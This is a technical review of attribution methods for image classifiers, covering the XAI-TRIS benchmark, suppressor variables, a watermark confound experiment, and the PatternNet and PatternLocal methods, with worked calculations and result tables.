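The sixteen attribution methods include permutation importance and the six methods introduced at the start (gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME and PatternNet), with SHAP in four versions. The others are mostly variations on the same ideas. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution compute gradients but drop negative values on the way back through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, so it works only for the convolutional network. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with that for a reference input. Deep Taylor decomposition is related to LRP, and PatternAttribution is related to PatternNet.

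Clark and colleagues mostly kept the software's default settings and used an all-zero image as the baseline. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this baseline is medium grey instead of the usual black. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition needed a different software library, so Clark and colleagues trained a second set of networks for them. The convolutional networks in that set had trouble learning XOR, so the researchers left these three methods out of that comparison.

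### Signal weights and accuracies

Every model had to reach a test accuracy of at least 80%. To find a suitable signal weight α, Clark and colleagues tried 20 values for each task and background, training ten models of each kind at every value. They then used one α per dataset for all the models and trained five of each kind. The table shows the average accuracies in percent. The contrast column uses the formulas given earlier to show how much brighter the figure is than its surroundings, in standard deviations of the background. It ignores the blurred edges and does not cover MULT, to which the formulas do not apply.

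| Task | Background | α | Contrast | Logistic regression | Perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | WHITE | 0.03 | 0.12 | 89.7 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| LIN | CORR | 0.02 | 0.08 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| LIN | IMAGENET | 0.1 | 0.44 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| MULT | WHITE | 0.64 | – | – | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| MULT | CORR | 0.04 | – | – | 89.2 | 98.5 |
| MULT | IMAGENET | 0.3 | – | – | 91.2 | 91.3 |
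| RIGID | WHITE | 0.575 | 10.8 | – | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| RIGID | CORR | 0.375 | 4.8 | – | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| RIGID | IMAGENET | 0.6 | 12 | – | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | WHITE | 0.1 | 0.31 | – | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| XOR | CORR | 0.1 | 0.31 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| XOR | IMAGENET | 0.2 | 0.71 | – | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The figures in LIN are far too faint to see, while those in RIGID are very bright. They are probably that bright because the perceptron classifies moving figures poorly. Even at a contrast of 10.8, it classifies only 88.9% of the WHITE images correctly. The convolutional network classifies all of them correctly and presumably could have done so with much fainter figures, but it used the same images as the perceptron.

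Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results because objects in realistic images rarely stand out so much. They suggest that another study could fix the signal weight α for all tasks and backgrounds, but accuracy would then usually differ between backgrounds. At α = 0.02, even the best possible classifier would get only about 82% of the LIN WHITE images right, compared with the 100% that the trained models reach on LIN CORR.

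### No method comes out best

For any given task and model, most of the methods got similar scores. The gradient-based methods resembled one another, and so did three of the SHAP versions, even though their inventors designed them for different purposes. DeepSHAP, for example, is meant for deep networks but had no consistent advantage on the convolutional network. (Clark and colleagues note that this network may not be deep enough to show one.)

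The scores were also low. In many cases no method had an IMA above about 0.5, so half or more of the importance lay outside the mask. Only four averages exceeded 0.8, all for the convolutional network on RIGID: LRP on WHITE and IMAGENET, and Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP on WHITE. These maps are very good, since the score expected by chance in this task is about 0.04.

The brightness of the figures probably helped these three methods. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and the other two methods also tend to give bright pixels more importance. In RIGID WHITE, a figure pixel is about 13.5 times as far from the grey baseline as the average background pixel. If the gradients alone gave an IMA of 0.25, multiplying them by these distances would raise it to about 0.82.

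Brightness can explain only part of this result, because the image itself, used as a map, would score about 0.18. The convolutional network's gradients must already be larger on the figure. But the same gradients would give a much lower score if the figure were fainter.

LIME failed on every task and with every model. It did better on the small 8 by 8 images, which suggests that the number of pixels was the problem. LIME fits one coefficient per pixel, and fitting 4,096 coefficients takes a great many altered copies of the image. Later tests in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also suggest that the settings were part of the problem. LIME's maps improved markedly when it described the images with a smaller number of shared patterns, but got worse when it grouped the pixels into square patches. The XAI-TRIS result is therefore a good reason to be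 wary of LIME's default settings on images, but only weak evidence against the method itself.

Scores varied more on the three non-linear tasks than on LIN. Most methods did better on MULT, where the figures stay in place, than on RIGID. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had done well in the earlier linear benchmark, did well again on LIN but lost their advantage on most of the other tasks. Clark and colleagues had expected consistent trends across tasks but did not find them, so a good score on a linear problem is weak evidence that a method can be trusted on a non-linear one.

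### Why an edge filter beat nearly every method

The Laplace filter outscored nearly all the attribution methods on RIGID and XOR with CORR backgrounds. On RIGID CORR, it beat every method applied to the perceptron and ranked near the top for the convolutional network.

The arithmetic of smooth noise explains most of this. The standard Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. On a WHITE background the result varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5, measured in units of the background's own standard deviation. On a CORR background, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal, it varies by only about 0.014. At the blurred edge of a figure, the filter's output is very roughly a tenth of the figure's contrast:

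| Images | Output at the figure's edge | Typical output on the background |
|---|---|---|
| RIGID, CORR | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| XOR, CORR | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| LIN, CORR | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| RIGID, WHITE | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The filter picks out the figure almost perfectly in RIGID CORR and fairly well in XOR CORR. In LIN CORR the figure is too faint for the filter to pick out, and half of the mask is empty anyway. With WHITE backgrounds, the filter mostly amplifies the noise, even when the figures are as bright as in RIGID. Its success therefore depends on both smooth backgrounds and sharply bounded figures.

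### The same method gives different maps for different models

The choice of model made little difference to the scores on LIN but a large difference on the other tasks. The convolutional network had better maps on RIGID and also did well on the photographic backgrounds. The perceptron had relatively better maps on MULT and XOR, where the figures stay in the same place. The perceptron's example maps tended to be noisier, especially with photographic backgrounds.

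Clark and colleagues suggest that each model does best where its structure suits the task. The dimensions of the convolutional network support this. Each of its four blocks widens the patch that a unit responds to by four pixels, three from the filter and one from the pooling, so a unit in the last block responds to a patch of 17 by 17 pixels. A RIGID figure, including its blurred edges, is at most 16 pixels long, so one unit can cover a whole figure wherever it appears, without input from the rest of the image. In the perceptron, every first-layer unit connects to every pixel. Since a figure could appear anywhere, the weights have to cover the whole image, and in any one image most of them fall on background.

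In MULT and XOR, the blocks are twice as wide and a T is 24 by 16 pixels before blurring, which is too large for one unit of the convolutional network to cover. The perceptron can learn large weights at the two fixed places and small ones elsewhere.

Model accuracy alone does not explain differences in map quality. On RIGID CORR, the perceptron was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, yet their maps differed particularly widely in IMA. The 8 by 8 images are stronger evidence. The perceptron was the better learner there, since it learned RIGID at a lower signal weight, but most methods still produced better maps for the convolutional network.

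The performance of permutation importance depended strongly on the model. Its IMA was high on many tasks with the convolutional network but poor with the perceptron, so testing it on only one of the two would have been misleading.

Clark and colleagues tested a single perceptron and a single convolutional network, and they point out that their results cannot represent all neural networks. Two later studies reuse the benchmark. Clark and colleagues' own study of whitening uses all three kinds of model, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses a perceptron and a small convolutional network. Neither study tests a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Vision transformers are not restricted to small neighbourhoods as convolutional networks are, so they would be a good test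 of the explanation above.

The two studies are also not fully independent of the original, because Haufe is an author of both. But his two co-authors on the second study work at the Technical University of Denmark.

### Is the method or the model at fault?

IMA may be low because the attribution method assigns importance to pixels that the model does not use, or because the model responds to the background. The benchmark counts both as false-positive attribution.

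LIN WHITE is a useful case because it has no suppressors and the best possible classifier is known. That classifier would ignore the background and get about 92% of the images right, while the trained logistic regression gets 89.7%. If small random errors spread evenly over the regression's 4,096 weights account for the whole difference, then roughly 40% of the total absolute weight lies on the background, because the tiny errors add up over more than 3,000 background pixels.

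The gradient method returns exactly these weights, so its map would get an IMA of only about 0.6. The map describes the model correctly, and the model is within about two percentage points of the optimum. The low score is therefore not evidence of a faulty method, though it is informative for someone who wants to know where the figure is.

The scores vary more with the task and the model than with the method. This also suggests that the models are the main problem, since scores on the same model would probably differ more if the main problem were the methods.

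But methods can also share a flaw. In the two-feature example, most of them gave importance to the suppressor even though the classifier was the best possible. On CORR images, some of the importance in a map may therefore come from imperfect training, and some may be importance that would appear even with a perfect model. The benchmark's scores combine the two. Running the methods on networks with hand-set weights would separate them, because the researcher would know exactly which pixels the network uses.

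Clark and colleagues worry that people will lose trust in models if equally accurate ones have different explanations. This is a problem for a user who expects the map to show what distinguishes a T from an L. But two networks can solve the same task using different pixels, and in that case their maps should differ.

### Does the drop from WHITE to CORR show suppression?

In most cases, scores fell and varied more when the background changed from WHITE to CORR. The fall was clearest for RIGID on IMA. Clark and colleagues conclude that this confirms their main hypothesis and attribute the difference to suppressor variables.

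The table of signal weights makes the conclusion less certain. In RIGID, α drops from 0.575 to 0.375 when the background changes from WHITE to CORR, and the lower α reduces the contrast from 10.8 to 4.8. In the earlier example, multiplying gradients by pixel values raised the IMA from 0.25 to 0.82. With the CORR contrast, the same gradients would reach only 0.67. Part of the fall could therefore come from the fainter figures alone, and this effect would lower the scores of the very methods that did best on RIGID WHITE.

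In MULT, α drops from 0.64 in WHITE to 0.04 in CORR. If a figure pixel has the value 1, as assumed earlier, the noise inside the figure keeps 36% of its strength in WHITE and 96% in CORR, so the images would differ greatly even without the smoothing. The change in LIN is smaller, with contrasts of 0.12 and 0.08 on the two backgrounds. Only XOR has the same α and almost the same accuracy on both backgrounds, so it allows the fairest comparison. Clark and colleagues report the fall for most cases but don't single out XOR.

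Other observations from the same experiment do support suppression as the explanation. In many CORR images, the maps for the logistic regression and the perceptron show "halos" of importance just outside the figure, where pixels are most useful for cancelling noise. A fainter figure would lower the score, but there is no obvious reason why it would move the false importance there.

The accuracy on LIN CORR also shows that the models subtract noise shared between pixels. The contrast there is only 0.08, and the noise under a figure is so strongly correlated that averaging over many pixels barely reduces it. A classifier that compared the average brightness of the two places where a figure can appear would be right about 53% of the time, whereas all three models were right at least 99.9% of the time. They could do some of this subtraction with pixels inside the mask, since the blurred edges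 of a figure contain much less signal than its middle.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* partly removes the problem with α. It compares its own method, PatternLocal, with older methods on LIN, XOR and RIGID. The tests cover signal weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on both backgrounds, so each WHITE result has a CORR counterpart with the same α. On RIGID CORR, the edge filters still matched or beat the attribution methods, including PatternLocal, so this part of the original result does not depend on the α that Clark and colleagues chose. On XOR, PatternLocal did better than the filters.

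A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the effect of correlation directly. It uses XOR images of 8 by 8 pixels, keeps α at 0.2 and gradually replaces independent noise with smoothed noise:

noise = β × smoothed noise + (1 − β) × independent noise

The background is WHITE at β = 0 and CORR at β = 1. As β increased, every method except PatternLocal scored worse. Since α stayed the same, fainter figures cannot explain the decline.

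If both kinds of noise in the mixture are equally strong, they partly cancel at β = 0.5, and the combined noise has only 71% of its usual standard deviation. The figures are therefore easiest to see in the middle of the range, and results there aren't strictly comparable with those at the ends. Results at the two ends are comparable with each other and show the same decline. A figure is more strongly correlated with its surroundings in the small images than in the large ones, so the effect may be weaker at 64 by 64 pixels.

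In the whitening study, Clark and colleagues used five transformations to decorrelate the pixels of 8 by 8 CORR images, then trained new models on the results. Averaged over all tasks and methods, the best three transformations brought the EMD score and precision nearly back to the WHITE level, as one would expect if correlation caused the drop. However, removing the correlation from smooth noise also amplifies fine detail, including the outline of the figure, which makes the figure easier to see.

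These results are good evidence that correlated noise lowers the scores even when α stays fixed. It is harder to show that the models' use of suppressors causes the drop, because smoothing the background also makes the figure's edges stand out. In the earlier example of a pixel in the arm of a T, the best way to cancel the noise was to compute x₁ − 0.55·(x₂ + x₃), where x₂ and x₃ lie on either side of x₁. With 0.5 in place of 0.55, this is a one-dimensional Laplace filter. A network that cancels smooth noise this way is also detecting edges, so importance around a figure's outline is consistent with both noise cancellation and edge detection.

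## Whether visible structure or suppression drives the false positives

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues found that many attribution methods could not clearly beat an edge filter. The methods may therefore highlight whatever stands out in a picture, whether or not it acts as a suppressor. In February 2026, the same group published an experiment that compares the two explanations using ordinary photographs in which the researchers control one conspicuous object, a watermark.

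### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each have it, so it gives no information about the animal. The third version has no watermarks.

The watermark is a light, translucent logo with a line of text. It covers 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the image, and lightens a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. It sits at the top centre in one series of experiments and at random places in another.

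For each version, the researchers made five random splits into training, validation and test images and trained five convolutional networks on each split. The table shows how well the networks separate dogs from cats when the watermark's position is random, measured by the AUROC for ranking dog pictures above cat pictures.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
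|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Balanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks performs much worse once the watermark no longer predicts dogs, so these networks did learn the watermark. They also learned to recognise the animals. A classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded images and 0.50 on the other two sets.

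This check matters because a network may not use a watermark, even one that predicts the class perfectly, if the rest of the picture is informative enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) prevents this by reassigning some labels, which weakens the original evidence so that the model has to use the watermark. The cat and dog pictures still contain their original evidence, so the exact importance a correct map should give the watermark is unknown.

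### Four explanations and what they predict

The researchers tested deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two variants of LRP. LRP-ε follows the basic rule, while LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. They computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark, and scored each map by the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average importance per watermark pixel / average importance per pixel in the whole image

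Both averages use absolute values. A score of 1 means that the area's average importance equals that of the whole image. A score of 2 means that the area, which covers 12% of the image, gets 24% of the importance. For pictures without the watermark, the score uses the pixels where the watermark would have been.

Four explanations of what drives importance make different predictions for watermarked pictures:

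| What drives importance | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: association with the target | high | low | low |
| Suppression: use in cancelling noise, as well as informativeness | high | high | low |
| Novelty: absence from the training images | low | low | high |
| Salience: standing out in the picture | high | high | high |

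The watermark is a potential suppressor in the balanced data. It doesn't indicate the animal, but it changes the pixels beneath it, so a network can benefit from correcting for it.

### The watermark shows up whatever the network learned

These are the average scores on watermarked pictures when the watermark's position is fixed:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
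|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the averages lie between 0.97 and 1.24. On watermarked images, the Laplace filter scores 1.7 and the image itself, used as a map, scores 1.4, although neither uses a network.

The pattern fits salience best. Across all three groups of networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explains 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explains only 2% to 3%. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect properties of the test picture and depend little on the model.

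The evidence for the first part of this conclusion is strong, but the second part goes too far. The 2% to 3% comes from an analysis that includes the pictures without watermarks, where the training made little difference. The published averages and standard errors imply that among watermarked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. If we draw one watermarked picture from each group, the LRP-αβ score from the confounded networks will be higher roughly 75% of the time. This assumes normally distributed scores, and each score is already an average over five networks. A 75% rate is better than chance, but too low to diagnose a network from a single map.

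The high scores in the last column may also describe the networks correctly. When watermarks appear on half of the pictures, AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 for the networks trained without watermarks, but only by about 0.01 for the balanced networks, so the drop can't be mainly due to the watermark hiding the animals. The unfamiliar watermark apparently disturbs the output of the first group, while the balanced networks have learned to classify pictures despite it. By the model-based definition of importance, the watermark should then get more importance in the first group, and it does.

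Taking absolute values may hide another difference. If Integrated Gradients used the unmarked copy of each image as its baseline, only the pixels changed by the watermark could receive importance, and their signed scores would sum to the watermark's effect on the output. The researchers had both copies but used the default all-zero baseline. This fairly tests ordinary practice, since a user who doesn't already suspect the watermark would have no unmarked copy, but it is a poor test of what the method can do.

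### Other experiments with planted signals

An independent group had already found that maps highlight a visible mark that the model does not rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to one class of hand X-rays and trained networks to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to pictures from other classes and counted a network as relying on it if more than 85% of those pictures moved to the tagged class. For the networks they counted as normal, fewer than 10% moved.

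They then measured how similar the maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Two random images score far below 0.1 on this measure. Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the normal ones. In a dog-breed task, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so the maps barely distinguished the two kinds of network.

They also tested a signal that hardly stands out, a slight blur of the background. The attribution methods failed to show it reliably even when the network depended on it. This supports the salience explanation because the methods missed an informative feature that was inconspicuous. The watermark study has no such condition.

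Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that similarity scores can miss information in the maps. For each of several planted signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With Integrated Gradients maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 98% on one of coloured 3D shapes. On the 3D shapes, the classifier succeeded even for pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps.

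RIW could miss the same kind of information, because it reduces a map to one number. But the result offers little help to a doctor looking at a heatmap. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the signal was already known, and nobody has such a collection for an undiscovered shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. Participants who had not been told about possible false signals did not reliably reject the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation tested.

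### Reversing light and dark

A watermark adds both brightness and sharp edges. To separate the two, the watermark study reversed the encoding, so that 0 meant the lightest colour and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures look the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the original ones.

For GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it in all three groups of networks. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no clear change for the third group. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as the Laplace filter did, so the two LRP variants produced opposite results on the same images.

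The choice of baseline explains much of this, because Integrated Gradients gives more weight to pixels whose values are far from its baseline, which is zero here. A mid-grey pixel under the watermark is 0.8 to 0.9 in the normal encoding but only 0.1 to 0.2 in the reversed one. Apart from the retraining, reversing the encoding affects this method in the same way as replacing its black baseline with a white one.

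"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for the effect, because people would find the watermark equally conspicuous in either encoding, yet some methods give it less importance in one than in the other. Those methods respond mainly to large pixel values, and the others seem to respond more to edges.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures. The researchers used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version had an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded pictures but only 0.64 on balanced ones, so the networks relied heavily on lightness.

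The researchers then measured the importance given to the lightness values, relative to the average of the three channels. For four of the five methods, brightened pictures scored higher than normal ones and darkened pictures scored lower, regardless of the training data. This ordering can't be right for the confounded networks, because darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle. Average lightness was about 0.33 in the darkened pictures, 0.5 in the normal ones and 0.67 in the brightened ones, so methods that multiply by the input value would tend to produce this ordering.

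Unlike the other methods, deconvolution showed the correct pattern, though the effect was small. It gave more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures when the training data were confounded, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. In the watermark experiment, it was no better than the other methods at separating confounded from balanced training, so its success may be specific to the lightness task.

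### The horse pictures with a source tag

The watermark study also raises doubts about a well-known success of LRP. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers for a standard photo dataset in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag near the bottom. For one classifier, the LRP map of a horse picture concentrated on the tag. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already used LRP to compare the same two types of classifier and look for flaws in the data.

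The watermark study suggests that the tag may have appeared in the map because it was conspicuous, and that it merely happened to be informative too. This is possible, but the conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag does not depend on the map. The map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect this, and they confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

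The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The second classifier was a convolutional network, and its LRP map of the same picture highlighted the horse and rider. Removing the tag changed neither the network's output nor its map. If LRP just highlighted conspicuous objects, the tag should have appeared in both maps. However, the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, and the watermark study shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

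Another experiment in the 2019 paper is harder to reconcile with the idea that the maps are largely independent of the model. The researchers trained convolutional networks to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They saved each network at 200 stages of training and computed LRP maps for the same recorded frames each time. Relative importance, measured much like RIW, increased first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the tunnels that a skilled player digs through the wall. Since the frames stayed the same, their brightness and edges can't explain the change. The experiment shows that training affects LRP maps, but there was no known correct map to check them against.

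### What this means for the suppressor account

In their April 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues list the bias towards salient features as a further problem alongside suppression. This bias does not affect the proof for linear models, because the two-feature model has no edges or bright areas. But the watermark study shows that false positives in image networks need not come from suppression. All five methods gave the watermark less importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without watermarks, whereas they would have given it more if suppression had been the main cause.

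The experiment is not a sensitive test for suppression, though. The watermark lies on top of the pixels it disturbs, and the researchers did not measure how much the balanced networks used the watermark to correct those pixels. In XAI-TRIS, the suppressors lie beside the figure and can greatly improve accuracy.

The bias towards visible structure also can't explain most of the low scores in XAI-TRIS. On the WHITE and CORR backgrounds, the figure is the only object with an outline, and it lies entirely within the mask. Methods that favour edges or brightness should therefore score better, especially in RIGID, where the figures are very bright. Methods that multiply by pixel values could highlight the smooth clouds in CORR, but a cloud is as likely to lie over the mask as over any other area of the same size. This would make scores vary more from image to image without lowering the average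 much when the figure is faint. Photographic backgrounds, however, contain edges and bright areas unrelated to the class. False positives there could come from visible structure or suppression, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

The watermark study draws a similar lesson for benchmark design. It warns that test objects that stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may make attribution methods look better than they are, and it recommends informative features that match their surroundings in brightness and contrast. The study used only one type of convolutional network for each of two photograph tasks, with default settings for the attribution methods. It also did not measure how much importance the methods assigned to the animals, so the cats and dogs may sometimes have scored as high as the watermark.

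## Methods designed to remove suppressors, and how they score

The activation pattern gives a suppressor zero importance, but only for a linear model. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues made the first attempt to get the same result for models that can solve XOR or RIGID. Four more methods followed in 2025 and 2026. Haufe co-authored all four, so they are based on the same view of what a correct map is.

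### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues treated every neuron as a small linear model. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, h = w·x, and passes the sum on only if it is positive. Since the sum is linear, it has an activation pattern of its own:

a = Cov(x, h) / Var(h)

PatternNet uses these patterns in three steps:

1. Run the training data through the trained network and compute the pattern of every neuron.
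2. Record which neurons are active for the image in question.
3. Go back from the class score one layer at a time. Each active neuron passes its share on to its inputs in proportion to its pattern, and inactive neurons pass on nothing.

Using weights instead of patterns in the third step would give the ordinary gradient. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern, wⱼaⱼ, which measures how much of the score comes from the signal in each input. In the two-feature model, the weights were 0.70 and −0.71, and the patterns were 0.91 and 0. PatternNet therefore returns 0.91 and 0, up to a constant factor, and PatternAttribution returns 0.64 and 0.

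This works very well on LIN. The weights of the best linear classifier are the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the two classes' average images. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix leaves just that difference, a bright T in one corner and a dark L in another. The map is the same for every image, which is correct for LIN because its mask always contains both figures.

In XOR, the patterns have to go through the network layer by layer because the covariance between a pixel of the T and the network's final output is zero. A bright T is equally common in both classes. But if a hidden neuron adds the T and the L, its sum rises with both, so its pattern shows both figures. If a neuron subtracts one from the other, its pattern also shows both, with opposite signs. The map therefore marks the T and the L whichever neuron is active, and the signs don't affect the scores.

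Clark and colleagues found that PatternAttribution had the highest IMA of all sixteen methods for the perceptron on both LIN and XOR with WHITE backgrounds, and for the logistic regression on LIN WHITE. WHITE images contain no suppressors, so removing suppressors cannot explain this lead. A likelier reason is that with independent noise, a background pixel's pattern value is proportional to its own weight, so PatternAttribution in effect squares the weight. Squaring makes small erroneous weights much smaller relative to large ones. If 60% of the logistic regression's absolute weight lies in the mask, as estimated earlier, squaring alone would raise that share to more than 80%.

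Both methods do worse on RIGID, where the figure moves, than on tasks with fixed figures. Each neuron has a single pattern, computed over the whole training set. In the perceptron, a neuron that responds to figures in many places gets a pattern that averages over all of them. In the convolutional network, a filter has one pattern for all positions, and fewer than a tenth of its windows in any image touch the figure, so the pattern describes mostly background.

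Smooth noise adds to the problem. On CORR images, multiplying by the covariance matrix spreads a weight on one pixel to the pixels around it, and the result is still at 37% of its peak 20 pixels away. In the best linear classifier, the spread-out weights from different pixels cancel outside the figure. They may not cancel for a hidden neuron, because it was never trained to estimate the class by itself.

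### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, doesn't look inside the network. It computes an activation pattern for a simple stand-in model around one input x*:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near x*, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
2. Compute the linear model's output, ỹ = w·x, for the real training inputs.
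3. Give each training input a weight that falls with its distance from x*.
4. Regress each feature on ỹ in this weighted sample. The slope is the feature's importance.

aⱼ = Cov_local(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var_local(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ stabilises the regression. It divides every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the relative importance of the features. The inputs can be pixels, patches of pixels or a smaller number of shared image patterns.

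*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* illustrates the method with a version of XOR that has three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d,  y = sign(s₁s₂)

The signals s₁ and s₂ and the noise d are independent Gaussian variables. The third feature, x₃, contains only noise, but a classifier needs it to recover the signals, since s₁ = x₁ − x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃).

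The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For an input with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, it is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor gets half of the total importance. To compute the pattern, suppose that d has variance 1, like the signals, and use the covariance matrix of the whole dataset:

```
          x₁   x₂   x₃     weight     pattern
x₁         2   −1    1       −1         −1
x₂        −1    2   −1        1          1
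x₃         1   −1    1        2          0
```

The last row gives 1×(−1) − 1×1 + 1×2 = 0, so the suppressor receives no importance, while the informative features keep their gradients. The suppressor cancels for any input because the three weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. Martin and Haufe group PatternLocal with methods that look at one feature at a time and so cannot detect interactions. The example shows that this is too harsh, since x₁ and x₂ matter only in combination and still receive importance. The local weights contain the interaction because the slope for x₁ depends on s₂.

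### The neighbourhood has to be wide

The paper claims that the suppressor's score is zero for any local weighting that depends only on distance. The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, as in the table above, but PatternLocal uses covariances within the neighbourhood, which are different.

With Gaussian data and weights of exp(−‖x − x*‖² / 2b²), the local covariance matrix has a simple form:

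Cov_local = (Cov(x)⁻¹ + I/b²)⁻¹

Here b is the width of the neighbourhood and I is the identity matrix. When b is very large, this is the ordinary covariance matrix. When b is very small, it approaches b²·I, because the data in a tiny neighbourhood are spread evenly in all directions and the features are practically uncorrelated. Multiplying the weights w by b²·I only rescales them, so the pattern becomes proportional to w and again assigns importance to the suppressor.

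In the example, the suppressor's score divided by that of an informative feature is 2/(1 + b²) in absolute value:

| Width b | Suppressor relative to x₁ or x₂ | Suppressor's share of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Close to 0 | 2 | 50% |

The claim therefore holds only in the limit, as the neighbourhood grows without bound. In the paper's simulation with 2,500 points, the average suppressor score was close to zero, which is what a wide neighbourhood would produce.

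Small neighbourhoods cause a second problem. The covariance formula assumes that the data have a weighted average of zero, but the average of a neighbourhood around x* is close to x*. If the data are centred on the whole dataset's average rather than the neighbourhood's, shrinking the neighbourhood gives a map proportional to x*, which is a scaled copy of the image. The suppressor's score is then wrong in a different way.

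PatternLocal sets the two neighbourhood widths separately, so one can use a narrow neighbourhood for the linear model and a wide one for the covariances. The result is then local only in its weights. That seems a reasonable compromise when the noise behaves the same way everywhere, as it does in XAI-TRIS. If the correlation between features differed between regions of the data, a wide neighbourhood would give the wrong correction.

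### PatternLocal's scores

The paper reports that on XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat all other methods on XOR and RIGID for the perceptron, except on RIGID CORR, where it beat the other attribution methods by a wide margin but not the edge filters. A moving figure on smooth noise is hard for any method that uses one covariance matrix for all images, for the same reasons that affect PatternNet.

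PatternLocal's example maps improved most visibly on WHITE backgrounds, which have no suppressors to remove, so part of the gain must come from something else. The covariance matrix is a good candidate. In XOR WHITE, only the figures make pixels vary together, so multiplying any weights by the covariance matrix strengthens whatever they have in common with the figures. At α = 0.2, even random weights would give a map with about half its importance on the figures, which cover an eighth of the image (ignoring the blurred edges and assuming a wide neighbourhood).

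PatternLocal regresses on ỹ instead of the true label because its map is meant to explain the model, not the task. Using ỹ doesn't fully achieve this if a map of random weights already looks good. Running PatternLocal on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the data alone. The effect can't explain the good results on RIGID WHITE, though, because no figure has a fixed place there.

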